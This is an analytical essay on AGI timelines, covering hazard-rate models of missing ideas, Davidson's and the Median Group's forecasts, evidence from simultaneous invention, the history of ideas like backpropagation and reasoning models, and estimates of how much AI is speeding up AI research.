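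Parallel search looks faster partly because in the formula each search has its own researchers. Suppose instead that a fixed group splits evenly between two missing ideas, and that halving the people halves the hazard rate, to 0.05 a year for each idea. The hazard rate for finding one or the other is then 0.1. Once one is found, everyone moves to the remaining idea, which raises its hazard rate to 0.1. These are the same rates as when the whole group searches for the ideas in sequence. Parallel search saves time only if it brings in people who couldn't have helped with the other idea, as when roboticists work on planning while language researchers work on memory.

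### When more people join the search

If the hazard rate is proportional to the number of researchers, and that number grows at a rate g, the hazard rate after t years is r₀ × exp(gt), where r₀ is its value today. The chance of finding the idea then depends on the total hazard built up over the period, which is

H = r₀ × (exp(gt) − 1) / g

and the chance of success is 1 − exp(−H). With r₀ = 0.1 and growth of 20% a year, continuously compounded, H is 3.19 after ten years and the chance is 96%, up from 63% without growth. The median wait falls from 6.9 years to 4.3. In effect, the ten years contain 32 years of searching at today's pace.

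The formulas for several ideas still work if H replaces rt. Two ideas in sequence then have an 83% chance of arriving within ten years, and three have a 62% chance. With this kind of growth, three ideas would be almost as likely to arrive in that time as one idea without growth, which has a 63% chance.

But 20% growth is fast and means 7.4 times as many researchers after ten years. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy assumed that the total years of work by AI researchers would grow by 7%, 11% or 16% a year in its low, central and high estimates. Those rates would give one idea a 77%, 84% or 92% chance. People are also no longer the only source of effort. METR's *Q* (2026), a note from an organisation that tests AI systems, found that reports of software vulnerabilities accelerated sharply in 2026.

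Doubling the number of researchers may not double the chance of success, because some will try the same things. If the hazard rate grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, 20% annual growth in researchers raises the hazard rate by 10% a year, and the chance of success within ten years is 82%.

### When ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, which they defined as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They found that keeping up Moore's law in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about four decades, that means effort grew by about 7% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, and progress stayed steady.

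If the number of researchers grows at a rate g and each one's chance of success falls at a rate d, the hazard rate likewise grows at g − d. When g equals d, the hazard rate stays constant, and the chance of finding one idea within ten years returns to 63%. If the number of researchers grows by 20% a year and each one's chance of success falls by 7% a year, the ten-year chance is 87%.

If the number of researchers stopped growing while productivity kept falling at 7%, the chance of finding the idea within ten years would be 51%, and the chance of never finding it would be 24%. The hazard rate would shrink so quickly that its total over all future time would be only about 1.4. An AI bust that froze the size of the field could therefore delay AGI by more than a few years, or even prevent it.

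I would not apply the chip figures directly to a single missing idea. Chip-making got harder because engineers had already used the easier improvements, but an undiscovered idea doesn't become harder to find just because another year passes. Rising difficulty is more relevant to the gaps between ideas. Suppose that AGI needs two ideas in sequence and that the second is half as likely as the first to turn up in any given year. The chance of having both within ten years falls from 26% to 15%. It returns to 26% if the number of researchers doubles every ten years, or grows by about 7% a year. If every further idea is twice as hard as the last, the field will eventually find roughly one for each doubling of its effort.

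In Davidson's researcher-based forecasts, each trial is a 1% increase in the total years of research done so far, so each trial takes more work than the last. If the field grows by 11% every year, the total eventually grows by 11% a year, and each year then contains about ten trials, however large the field becomes. Steady growth therefore produces a constant hazard rate, which only faster growth can raise.

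This is a sensible assumption for someone who doesn't know how difficult the idea is, though it may look too pessimistic for a single idea whose difficulty is fixed. It means the idea is about as likely to arrive during the next doubling of total effort as during the one after that. The 96% figure, by contrast, requires a forecaster to know today's hazard rate and that it will rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

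### Why several ideas barely lowered Davidson's forecast

In the "conjunctive" version of Davidson's model, AGI requires several achievements. He compares this to asking whether, by 2036, someone will have found a unified theory of physics, put a person on Mars and built a tower over a kilometre tall. The achievements needed for AGI could be abilities, such as planning and memory, or breakthroughs.

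He gives each achievement its own version of the model he had used for AGI as a whole. If the first-year chance of an achievement is 1/N, its chance of happening within the first n years is n/(N − 1 + n), and the chance that all k have happened is

(n/(N − 1 + n))ᵏ

He then chooses N so that the chance of AGI within a century of 1956 stays the same. With one achievement and a first-year chance of 1/300, that chance is 25%. With two achievements, each needs a first-year chance of about 1/101.

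Requiring several achievements slightly raises the probability of AGI by 2036, from 4.2% to 5.4%, although one would expect it to fall. With 100 achievements, the probability is 6.9%. Across the first-trial probabilities that Davidson tried, from 1/50 to 1/3,000, requiring more achievements multiplied the forecast by between one and two.

Part of the reason is that both models are set to give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2056. Needing two achievements makes success in the early decades very unlikely, which Davidson finds realistic, since AGI surely had a better chance of appearing in 1970 than in 1957. The single-achievement model gives AGI an 18% chance of having arrived by the end of 2020, while the two-achievement model gives it only 15%. The two-achievement model therefore has more probability left for 2021 to 2056.

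The other reason is that the model rules out only that AGI has already arrived, so it allows for some of the achievements having happened. With two achievements, it gives a 56% chance that one of them had happened by the end of 2020. Most of the 5.4% comes from that possibility. The table shows how the forecast changes with other assumptions. Davidson published the first two figures, and the rest follow from his formula.

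| Assumption | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| One achievement, first-year chance 1/300 | 4.2% |
| Two achievements, number still missing unknown | 5.4% |
| Two achievements, exactly one known to be missing | 8.9% |
| Two achievements, both known to be missing | 0.8% |
| Two achievements, each with a first-year chance of 1/300, number still missing unknown | 1.4% |

Claiming that two ideas are still missing adds information Davidson left out, so anyone who claims this and accepts his other inputs should use the 0.8% figure. Davidson discusses this way of getting a low forecast only in an appendix, because it requires controversial judgements about the current state of AI. The last row shows the effect of dropping his other assumption, the fixed 25% chance within a century. He kept it because he had already accounted for AGI's many requirements when he chose 1/300. A forecaster who picked 1/300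 with a single idea in mind should lower the century figure before using his method.

In Davidson's sequential model, the steps must happen one after another, with at most one in any year. He ran simulations because the mathematics has no neat solution. The chance of success stays low for longer than in the simple model, but with ten steps the yearly chance overtakes the simple model's after about 50 years. The two then stay fairly close, again because the model makes no assumption about how many steps remain, and there may be only one.

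Both models treat the achievements as independent, so finding one quickly is not evidence that the others are easy. Davidson calls this fairly unrealistic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is an easy field, where each idea has a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, and a 50% chance that it is a hard field, where the rate is 0.02. One idea then has a 52% chance of arriving within ten years. If two ideas are sought in parallel, the chance that both arrive in that time is 39% if they are either both easy or both hard, but only 27% if the difficulty of each is independent of the other. Treating ideas as independent can therefore exaggerate how much a second one adds to the wait.

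### The Median Group's count of insights

The Median Group compiled a long list of AI insights, with a date and discoverer for each, and built an interactive model that turns the list into a forecast. According to *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, the group defined insights as advances in understanding that improve what AI can do without using more resources. It assumed that AGI needs more of them, because computing power is expensive and finite.

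The forecast Epoch AI describes fits a straight line to the cumulative number of discoveries since 1945 judged at least as significant as the LSTM (the network that the transformer replaced). The slope of the line is the number of new insights a year. The user then guesses what share of the total the field has already found. The list of discoveries doesn't provide this share, so the forecast depends heavily on the guess.

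Suppose, for illustration, that the field has found 200 insights and is adding two a year. If those 200 are 80% of the total, 50 remain, and finding them at that rate would take 25 years. If they are half the total, the wait is 100 years, and if they are a tenth, it is 900 years.

Users who would rather not pick one number can use a Pareto distribution, which gives some probability to very large totals. If n is the number found so far, and the chance that AGI needs more than x insights in all is (n/x)^α, then at c new insights a year the chance of having enough within t years is

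1 − (n/(n + ct))^α

When α is 1, this becomes Lindy's law, with n/c in place of the years already waited. The parameter α corresponds to the number of virtual successes in Davidson's model.

According to Epoch AI, the model gives a 4% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. Some of the figures in Epoch AI's review are its own interpolations. The formula comes close to these percentages if α is between 0.1 and 0.2. In that case, the model starts with more than a 60% chance that researchers have found less than a tenth of the insights they need. Its low probabilities would then come mostly from this starting assumption and very little from the history of AI.

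Epoch AI notes that the straight line could be too optimistic if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, or too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. Far more people work on AI now than in 1945, so a constant rate of discovery would mean that each insight has taken more work than the last, as has happened with computer chips. But the line may look straight partly because people compiling a history tend to include a few highlights from every decade.

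We also learn little about the size of insights by counting them. If discoveries came at shrinking intervals of a year, then half a year, then a third of a year, but each was worth half as much as the one before, their total value would never reach twice that of the first. When Epoch AI's staff combined five such forecasts, they gave the model a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.28 for Davidson's and 0.50 for Cotra's biological anchors.

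## What does simultaneous invention show about how long ideas take?

Two or more people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which sociologists call a multiple. For example, Alexander Graham Bell's patent application for the telephone reached the patent office only a few hours before Elisha Gray's. If an undiscovered idea had a 1% chance of turning up in any given year, two people would hardly ever find it in the same year. Many sociologists take multiples as evidence of ripeness, the state in which everything an idea depends on is available, so that someone is likely to have it soon. On this view, most of the time before a discovery is spent waiting for its prerequisites.

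### How common multiples are

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 "multiples", discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and evolution by natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. By 1961, Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, had more than 260 cases. He proposed that all discoveries are multiples in principle, so only those made once need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts one of his examples, the chemist Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings were unknown after his death and were rediscovered by other people.

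A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. Matt Clancy reviewed studies that tried to count both kinds of discovery in *How common is independent discovery?* Brian Potter made his own count from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* The first four rows below come from Clancy's review and the last from Potter's count.

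| What the researchers counted | Sample | Share with more than one independent finder |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research projects, 1966 | 1,947 scientists surveyed | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | almost all those solved | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 3,488 terms | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patent applications, 1996–2012 | 6.3 million | 0.02% |
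| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | about 190 | 38% |

The 1966 figure is inferred from the 1.2% of scientists in that survey who said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, about twice that share would be beaten by the end. The patent figure is tiny even though it counts every official dispute over who invented something first as a true multiple.

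Major inventions are therefore more than ten times as likely to be multiples as ordinary research results. Clancy thinks this is because important problems attract more people. The best evidence comes from proteins, where researchers can estimate a structure's importance before anyone has solved it. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley writes that almost all significant technologies are invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often come from accidents. Potter's count does not support a claim that strong.

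### From multiples to missed ideas

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave multiples a different explanation in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples will get one hand, some will get several, and some will get none. If the average number of hands per apple is m, the chance that an apple gets exactly k hands follows the Poisson distribution:

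mᵏ × exp(−m) / k!

When m is 1, 37% of the apples have no picker, 37% have one and 26% have more than one. So about 42% of the picked apples (26/63) have more than one picker. For every 1,000 apples, the formula predicts 184 with two pickers, 61 with three and 15 with four. Merton's list had 179 discoveries with two finders, 51 with three and 17 with four, but it had more with six or more finders than the formula predicts.

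Price's model shows that multiples can be common without discovery being inevitable. If ideas have one finder each on average, many are found more than once, but more than a third are never found. The psychologist Dean Simonton tested this further, as he summarises in his *Select Publication Abstracts*. In 1978 he found that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's, and inferred that a large share of possible discoveries are not made. A year later he examined 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and found that chance explained the pattern best, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius.

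The same formula can turn an observed share of multiples into an estimate of how many ideas people miss. If s is the share of found ideas that had more than one finder, then

s = 1 − m / (exp(m) − 1)

and the share that nobody finds is exp(−m). Potter's 38% gives m ≈ 0.89, so about 41% of comparable inventions would have gone unfound. For proteins, the 2.9% gives m ≈ 0.06 and a missed share of 94%.

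"Missed" here means missed for the time being. After someone announces a discovery, nobody can make it independently, so each idea has only a limited period in which to collect several finders. This makes it possible to estimate the wait itself. Suppose that a ripe idea has a hazard rate of r per year and that other researchers take w years to hear of the first discovery. If they are as likely to find it during those years as the field was before, the share of multiples is

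s = 1 − exp(−rw)

so r = −ln(1 − s)/w. If news takes a year to spread, Potter's 38% implies a hazard rate of 0.48 per year and an average wait of about two years once an invention is ripe. If news takes five years, the average wait is about ten years. The protein figure, with a one-year delay, implies 34 years.

Clancy similarly calculates that if someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing an ordinary result each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years. For an important result with a 10% yearly chance, the chance that nobody else will publish it falls to 12%. He concludes that the central body of knowledge would grow much the same without any particular researcher, but minor results would not.

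The method would be hard to use on AI research today. AI researchers usually post papers online as soon as they finish them, which shortens w, the time news takes to spread. With a hazard rate of 0.48 and a w of three months, only 11% of ideas would be multiples, although each would still arrive just as quickly. Secrecy at the leading companies lengthens w, so several of them can find the same trick without anyone outside knowing.

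### What the counts leave out

The estimates depend on what counts as the same idea. When Bell Labs tried to patent the transistor in 1948, it found that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar device in 1926. Potter thinks Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of his time, but counts his patent as an earlier description of the idea. If such descriptions and serious failed attempts count, 105 of Potter's 190 inventions (55%) were multiples, and the estimated share of missed ideas falls from 41% to 24%. Scientific discoveries raise the same problem. Michaël Bikard, who found 10,927 pairs of papers that other researchers regularly cite together, acknowledges in INSEAD Knowledge that some of these "twins" are more alike than others.

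The inventors must also have worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began after he obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Potter excluded cases like this when he could identify them.

Historical records are also incomplete. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. He believed that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. If so few people worked on a problem that a solution was unlikely, its eventual solution proves little about whether the time was ripe. Researchers who learn that someone has beaten them may also abandon their work and leave no record of it, so the true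 number of simultaneous discoveries may be higher than the lists show. Simonton thought the lists probably undercount discoveries that only a few people made independently.

The most serious problem is that lists of discoveries leave out the ideas nobody has found. Price's formula estimates their number by assuming that every idea has the same average number of finders. If instead half of all ideas had an average of 1 finder and the other half, which are much harder, had an average of 0.02, then 67% of all ideas would go unfound, compared with 37% in Price's model. But about 41% of the ideas that were found would be multiples, almost exactly what his model predicts, so a historian who saw only the discoveries could hardly tell which model was right.

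Clancy also worries about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter replies that his list includes some inventions of this kind and still has many multiples, though he calls this weak evidence. It is weaker still because the list comes from Wikipedia's timeline, which can't include an idea that everybody missed.

A more direct way to look for missed ideas is to study wars, which separate researchers who would otherwise read each other's work. After the First World War began, citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their pre-war share. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger showing that the topics of papers on the two sides then grew steadily further apart. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been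 stumped for 20 years by a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve. He then asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. If ideas always followed quickly once the groundwork existed, the two sides should have diverged much less.

### What three ideas in AI waited for

Some ideas in AI arrived quickly and others slowly. Developers use backpropagation to work out how each weight in a network should change. They could instead adjust the weights slightly, one at a time, and rerun the network to see how the error changes, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs. Backpropagation runs the network once, then applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, layer by layer. This finds the effect of every weight on the error with about as much computation as a few runs.

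Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method behind backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis in Finland. He used it to track how rounding errors build up in long calculations and didn't apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos worked it out in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and later applied it to networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it independently in the first half of the 1980s. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with a 1986 paper in *Nature*, which showed that networks trained this way form useful internal representations.

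Earlier work by Linnainmaa and Werbos shows that backpropagation had been possible for at least a decade before the cluster of discoveries in the 1980s, so the cluster doesn't mean the idea had only just become feasible. Compute was not the main obstacle, since the 1986 demonstrations used networks small enough for the larger computers of the 1970s. The demonstrations also needed little data. One missing insight was to give up the on/off units of early networks. A slight change in a weight doesn't change such a unit's output, so the chain rule can't show how to adjust the weight. Researchers had also lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a famous critique in 1969, so few people were looking for a way to train them. The biggest gains came much later. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used backpropagation to train AlexNet, which won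 an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The 26-year wait after 1986 was largely for data and compute. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million labelled images and ran on two graphics cards.

The residual connection, which lets information skip past a layer, arrived much faster. In 2014 the best image-recognition networks had about 20 layers, and adding many more made them worse. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one even on its own training images. This was strange, because the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and left its extra layers doing nothing. Their solution was to make each block of layers output

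F(x) + x

where x is the input and F(x) is whatever the block has learned. To do nothing, the block only has to make F(x) zero. They published this in December 2015 and trained a network with 152 layers. Seven months earlier Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published highway networks, in which each layer outputs

T(x) × H(x) + (1 − T(x)) × x

Here H(x) is what the layer has learned, and T(x) is a "gate" between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the input to replace. Both groups solved the problem within about a year of the leading networks becoming deep enough to have it. The main ingredient was much older, since the LSTM of 1997 already used gates to carry information unchanged through a sequence. Researchers didn't need the idea for deep networks until they could train networks that deep, which depended on data, compute and earlier training tricks.

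Kaiming He and colleagues called highway networks concurrent work in their paper on residual networks, but Schmidhuber describes a residual network as a highway network whose gates are always open. A historian who accepts his description would count one idea, possibly with one discoverer, while one who thinks the gates matter would count two ideas.

Reasoning models spread even faster, but not independently. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model's chain of thought, but kept the details secret and hid the full chains from users. On 20 January 2025, just over four months later, two Chinese companies released reasoning models and described how they had trained them. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5%, compared with 79.2%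 for the full version of o1. Outsiders had guessed that OpenAI's method involved a tree search over possible steps, or a second model that graded each step. DeepSeek reported trying both without success. The two companies relied mainly on checking final answers and rewarding correct ones.

This is closer to Hancock and the rubber sample than to Bell and Gray, because o1 had shown everyone that the approach worked. We can still learn something about what had been missing from how quickly o1 was copied. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had already trained a language model on its own chains of thought, keeping the ones that led to right answers, and DeepSeek had published its version of reinforcement learning in February 2024. The reasoning training didn't need much extra compute either. DeepSeek later put its cost for R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

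The most likely bottleneck was a base model good enough to learn from its own attempts. Before this training, DeepSeek's model got 15.6% of the AIME questions right. If it has the same chance of solving a practice problem, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed 93% of the time, which gives training something to reinforce. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would succeed at least once in only 1.6% of sets of 16. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley found a similar threshold on a simple number puzzle in January 2025. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, learned only to guess and stop, but those with 1.5 billion or more learned to search for an answer and check it. By late 2024, pre-training had given several companies models above the threshold.

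### When the wait is not for prerequisites

Some ideas were feasible for decades before anyone made much use of them. The rectified linear unit, which most image-recognition networks now use in some form, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Kunihiko Fukushima used it in a vision model in 1969, but it became standard only after 2010, when several groups showed that it made deep networks much easier to train. Any programmer with a neural network could have tried it in the 1990s by changing one line of code, though the networks of that period were usually too shallow to benefit much. The delay was shorter for chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to reason step by step. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers at Google published their paper on the technique in January 2022. For about 19 months, people with access to GPT-3 could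 have discovered it without changing any code, just by typing a different request.

Merton observed that scientists often publish discoveries that go unread until somebody makes them again. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists took them up only in 1900, after Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns had reached similar results. Merton thought repeated discovery was useful partly because an idea that several people announce is more likely to catch on. An idea can therefore be discovered soon after it is ripe and still go unused for years.

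How long it takes to find the ideas AGI may need therefore depends a lot on whether researchers know what to look for. Continual learning is a recognised problem with many people working on it, so it resembles the important results that Clancy gives a 10% chance of being discovered each year. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since at least 1989. If a solution had been ripe for discovery since then, the chance of going 37 years without one at that rate would be 0.9³⁷, or about 2%. Either the solution is much harder to find than Clancy's figure implies, or it was not ripe for most of that time.

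The first explanation is quite possible, because the 10% rate covers only discoveries that people eventually made. The second would be true if continual learning works well only in a network that already knows a great deal, as reinforcement learning on chains of thought apparently does. Such networks have existed since about 2020. With a 10% chance of success each year, six years of failure would be unsurprising (53% probability), and the median remaining wait would be between six and seven years.

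If continual learning did have to wait for such networks, a forecaster using Lindy's law should count from about 2020 instead of 1989, which would reduce the median wait from 37 years to about six. But forecasters usually learn what the last prerequisite was only after somebody has had the idea. Before September 2024, few people outside OpenAI could have said whether reasoning models still needed a better base model, a new algorithm or more compute.

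## Can compute, or AI itself, produce the missing ideas?

Reasoning models apparently became possible only after better base models, which took compute to build. If other ideas also depend on compute, companies can reach them sooner by buying more chips. They may also be able to hand part of the search for ideas to AI, which Anthropic was already doing on a large scale by late 2026. There is good evidence that AI speeds up research engineering, but much less that it can choose which idea to pursue.

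### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on compute is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and recommended two such methods, search and learning. Researchers usually work as if their compute were fixed, so they try to improve a system by building in what people know about the subject. This helps at first, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it eventually does better. In chess, for example, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs built around human understanding of the game.

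One reply is that search and learning were themselves ideas. More compute would not have trained deep networks well without backpropagation. In his response to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that image-recognition networks depend on convolution, which people designed so that a network could recognise an object anywhere in a picture.

Sutton could agree with this, since he is still looking for new learning algorithms himself. His lesson is about which ideas last. It suggests that a missing idea will probably be general and improve with scale, which counts against designs that contain a lot of hand-written knowledge. But forecasters can't use it to predict when the idea will arrive, because someone still has to find a general method before anyone can scale it.

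### What it costs to find an idea

Finding an idea can take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute the original researchers spent on each. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single eight-chip machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100, a standard AI chip a few years later. Today's largest training runs use over two million times as much compute as the transformer took. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no compute to test, because they only made the same calculations run faster.

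Barnett, who works at MIRI, wanted to know whether governments could slow AI down by limiting compute. He found that about half of the improvements he examined would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with eight H100s. But among the improvements that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

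His figures cover only the experiments reported in successful papers, so they leave out failed attempts and often the later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. Both could require a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

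Small experiments can also understate the value of an idea. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two, and together they cut it by less than a factor of ten.

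They then compared transformers with LSTMs at different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. At the amounts of compute common in 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. A researcher working only with tiny networks would therefore have seen a much smaller advantage for the transformer.

Another improvement whose benefit grew with scale was the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which is to increase data and parameters in equal proportion. Under an earlier rule, developers used less data. The two rules give similar results for small models, so the earlier rule's error was hard to notice until companies trained large ones.

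Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer supplied a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule 3.7. Because gains multiply, they compared logarithms:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

Two ideas therefore account for most of the explained gain, which supports the view that progress depends on a few big ideas. But the transformer was worth a factor of 352 only because companies kept increasing compute, which supports Sutton. The estimate also covers only pre-training and extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters.

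Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version of this dependence, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A further does nothing until T grows. In such a world, a company whose chips stopped increasing would soon gain nothing from new ideas. But the writers point out that researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because large scale was what they were preparing for. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other kinds.

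It is also unclear how far extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the only attempt to estimate this from AI companies' spending was inconclusive.

### Reasoning models as a test case

Reasoning models are the best recent example of progress that needed both an idea and compute. The idea was to apply reinforcement learning to long chains of thought. It worked because the base models had been trained with a lot of compute, and using more compute improved the results further. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the AIME mathematics contest and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1 solved 93% when it made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a scoring program chose among them.

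Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined AI progress afterwards using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks; METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. For each measure, the study fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

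On three of the four measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, had no such break. It allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break.

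This is strong evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that one idea was responsible. Over the same few months, developers also spent more compute on each answer, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning, and Epoch AI can't separate the effects. The speed-up also doesn't line up exactly with o1's release. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024, five months before o1, and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Progress on METR's measure sped up in October 2024, which fits o1's release better.

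### Should reasoning models count as a breakthrough?

Reasoning models probably count as a breakthrough if the term means an idea that gives AI an ability that scaling the old methods would not have given at a feasible cost. Scaling without reasoning training produced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI dropped, and models scaled this way still did badly on the ARC puzzles. The argument against is that the idea was conceptually small, since developers kept the transformer and combined methods they already had.

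The arrival of reasoning models poses a problem for the view that AGI depends on a missing idea, whether or not they count as a breakthrough. If they do, the field found one while scaling, seven years after the transformer, and scaling helped make it possible. If they don't, ordinary development fixed a weakness that many critics had considered fundamental, so a similar weakness today is poor evidence that AI needs a breakthrough.

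It seems better to count reasoning models as a breakthrough, because excluding them would mean defining breakthroughs by how surprising an idea is rather than by what it allows AI to do. Counting them makes it easier to believe that another breakthrough could arrive soon. But people who think key ideas are still missing can reasonably reply that reasoning models improved most where a program can check the answer. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress concentrate on mathematics and programming. Developers can't so easily check whether an assistant has exercised good judgement, or whether what it learned at work this month will still be useful next year.

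### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Claude could also lead many small projects without contributing much to the important ones.

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, offers a more independent view. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company with access to data on unreleased models. Their main finding, as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on the company's version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Zvi notes that METR's team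 had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR considers the estimate very uncertain and says the doubling could be overstated, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

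The public also has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details could help others go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". METR was told that AI mainly assists human researchers, but it saw signs that AI would soon do more by itself.

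Staff estimates are far higher than METR's. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Individual gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but thought it had made them faster. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May 2026, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

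### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues asked when better AI would keep speeding up AI research even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. By their rough estimate, research effort has had to triple each year to keep algorithmic efficiency tripling.

If algorithms become three times as efficient, past data on compute and ECI scores imply that AI gains about seven points on the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points must at least triple research effort, which means roughly 15% more effort per point.

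The estimate of how close AI is starts from a claim by Anthropic's staff that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. At that rate, seven more points would raise research effort by about 85%, not 200%.

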